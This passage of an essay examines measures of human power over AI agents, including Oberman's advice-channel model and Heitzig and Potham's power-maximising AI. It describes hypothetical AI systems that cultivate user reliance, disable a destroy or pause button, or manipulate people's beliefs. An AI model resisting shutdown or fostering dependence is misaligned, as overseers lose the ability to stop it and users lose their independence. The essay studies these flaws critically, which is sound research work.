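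Sen's example of the unconscious patient shows how the measure differs from effective freedom. While she is deciding what to write on the card in her purse, she can secure either treatment or no treatment, so she has 1 bit. Once she is unconscious, she has 0 bits, because she can no longer change what the card says and the measure counts only the options still open to her. On Sen's definition, she still has effective freedom.

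This calculation couldn't include an AI agent that read Ana's mind, because the agent would learn her goal without her doing anything. But an agent that noticed her searching for flats near her sister would be responding to an action, so it could raise her score just as if she had typed an instruction.

Yang and colleagues make a related point about empowerment. A person may still be able to end up in every room of a building, but only because others decide where to take her. Counting the rooms she could end up in would not reveal her loss of control, but measuring the effects of her own actions would.

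These calculations require a model of what would happen if the person had different goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest a check that needs only records of actual use. It compares how often people get what they pursue with how often they would get it by chance. An agent that always secures buyouts would satisfy 90 percent of its users if 90 percent want one. If users who want a buyout and users who want to stay are weighted equally, its rate drops to 50 percent, which is the rate expected by chance. An agent that followed instructions 80 percent of the time would score 80 percent, against the same chance rate of 50 percent. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend this comparison for monitoring an AI but not for training it, because training would corrupt the measurement.

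### A guarantee or goodwill

The law might oblige the provider of Ana's agent to pursue her goals, but the software fails one time in ten. Or the provider might be free to abandon her at any moment, and do so one time in ten. The agent succeeds nine times in ten in both cases, which gives Ana 2.78 bits, so the score doesn't show whether her power depends on the provider's favour.

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, proposes measuring a person's power as what she can guarantee whatever the AI tells her. He describes this as a quantitative version of Pettit's non-domination. He calculates it by finding the best policy she could follow if the AI always responded in the worst way for her.

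If the worst the provider can do is switch the agent off, the same idea implies that Ana can guarantee only the two of her eight goals that she reaches alone. Those two goals give her 1 guaranteed bit, and the other 1.78 bits depend on the provider's goodwill. If the law or a technical limit prevented the provider from cutting her off, some of those 1.78 bits would also be guaranteed.

The guarantee can be too strict to use alone. Sen's objection about the woman with willing volunteers applies here too, since Ana scores no higher with an excellent agent that has no legal obligation than with no agent at all. Reporting both figures would be more informative.

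Oberman pays particular attention to AI that only gives advice, which people can supposedly ignore. In his model, a person follows the advice some fraction of the time and otherwise does what she would have done anyway. Messages can increase that fraction. His example is a driver who stops checking an assistant's directions because they are usually right, and a year later can't work out the route alone. Suppose each message removes a tenth of Ana's remaining independence and she never regains any. After ten messages, she follows the advice about 65 percent of the time, so she can count on acting on her own judgment only about 35 percent of the time.

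An AI can have a reason to encourage reliance even if its developer rewards it only for the user's approval in each round. In one of Oberman's worked examples, the AI does best by simply answering in a fifteen-round session, but by cultivating reliance in a sixteen-round one. A safety test that used short sessions would miss this incentive.

### What an AI would do to raise the score

Heitzig and Potham want an AI to use their measure as its aim. The AI would favour actions that give people more power in the long run, though it wouldn't always choose the highest-scoring action, in case the measure left out something important. The total gives extra weight to people with little power. If two people have 1 bit each, no gain for one can make up for taking the other's last bit. This should give an AI more reason to protect bystanders such as Ana's flatmate than if it considered only its user.

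The AI wouldn't need to learn what anyone wants. Heitzig and Potham (2025) tested an earlier version of the idea in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, using a small simulated world where a locked door stood between a person and her goal. The AI treated every open square as a possible goal for her. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way.

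Most of their other results come from simple mathematical models. One concerns how often an AI should ask for confirmation. Suppose a person wants the AI to do either A or B, gives the wrong answer 10 percent of the time, and loses 1 percent of the value of success with each step of delay. If she contradicts herself when the AI asks her to confirm, she has to start again.

| Times she must give the same answer | Capability for each goal | Power in bits |
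| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.891 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.964 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.958 | 0.88 |

The AI should therefore ask for confirmation once and then obey. An AI that maximised empowerment would have no reason to ask, because empowerment takes no account of human mistakes. But the model assumes that a person's mistakes are independent of one another. If Ana approves messages without reading them, asking her again won't help.

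Heitzig and Potham also argue that their AI would avoid overwhelming people with options, but their formula can still give a longer menu a higher score. Suppose Ana is 20 times as likely to pick the option she wants as any particular wrong one. With five options, she picks correctly 83 percent of the time and scores 1.80 bits. Her score peaks at 2.40 bits with 19 options, even though she then picks correctly only 53 percent of the time and many people would prefer the shorter menu.

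Commitments can raise the score because they help people plan. If Ana has two unlabelled buttons, one for staying and one for leaving, she can only guess which is which. She then has a ½ chance of achieving each goal, which gives her a score of −1 bit. Labels that the AI must honour raise her score to 1 bit. More generally, Heitzig and Potham consider a perfectly rational person who thinks the AI might do anything it hasn't ruled out. They prove that an AI that can bind itself does at least as well, and usually better, by committing to whatever it would have done anyway.

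A binding promise would also protect Ana if the provider changed its mind, and a republican would value that protection most. But in this proof the AI would have behaved the same way without the promise, so the whole gain comes from Ana knowing how it will behave.

### The pause button and the destroy button

The result about stopping the AI is more troubling. In one simulation, a person has 100 bits of power while the AI is helping her and 90 while it isn't. A working pause button gives her another yes-or-no choice, worth 1 bit, but if she presses it, she loses the AI's 10 bits of help until she restarts the AI. The AI leaves the button working if the chance that she will press it at each opportunity is below about 1 in 11.

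A destroy button would also add a bit, but pressing it would permanently end the AI's help to her. The AI therefore disables the button unless she is very unlikely to use it. For most settings of the model, the AI lets her pause it but not destroy it.

The more useful the AI is, the less likely it is to accept a pause button. By Heitzig and Potham's approximation, if its help were worth 50 bits instead of 10, it would accept the button only if the probability of her pressing it were below about 1 in 50. The people who depended most on the AI would then be the least likely to have a way of stopping it.

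But the model counts these buttons only as extra options. People mainly want to be able to stop a delegate in case it goes wrong, whereas the AI in this model never does, so pausing it can only deprive the person of its help. Heitzig and Potham write that the AI might refuse to be paused or destroyed, or might manipulate what people believe about one another. They are unsure whether to call such behaviour undesirable when it increases people's power overall, and they ask for independent attempts to find flaws in the whole approach.

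### Planning for an AI that fails

As a correction, they suggest that the AI's model of the world include, at each step, some probability that the AI stops working, temporarily or permanently. A plan that left people helpless without the AI would then score worse.

Suppose one AI agent makes sure that Ana can still reach her two original goals alone and gives her a 0.9 chance at each of the other six. Another guarantees all eight goals, but she forgets how to do anything herself. With the first agent she has 2.78 bits of power while it works and 1 bit if it stops. With the second she has 3 bits while it works and 0 if it stops, so it would score higher if neither agent could fail. Heitzig and Potham's formula for long-term power gives extra weight to bad cases. If each agent has a 10 percent chance of failing, and we look one step ahead and set the formula's parameters to 1, the first scores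 2.46 bits and the second 2.23.

Heitzig and Potham also suggest including a probability that the AI becomes permanently corrupted and works to reduce people's power. That should make a destroy button more valuable, because pressing it could then protect people from the AI as well as deprive them of its help. This addition also brings the measure closer to Oberman's, though he assumes the worst, while they give it a probability.

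Somebody still has to choose that probability. If an AI that had always been helpful estimated it from its own record, it might put the probability close to zero and disable the button again.
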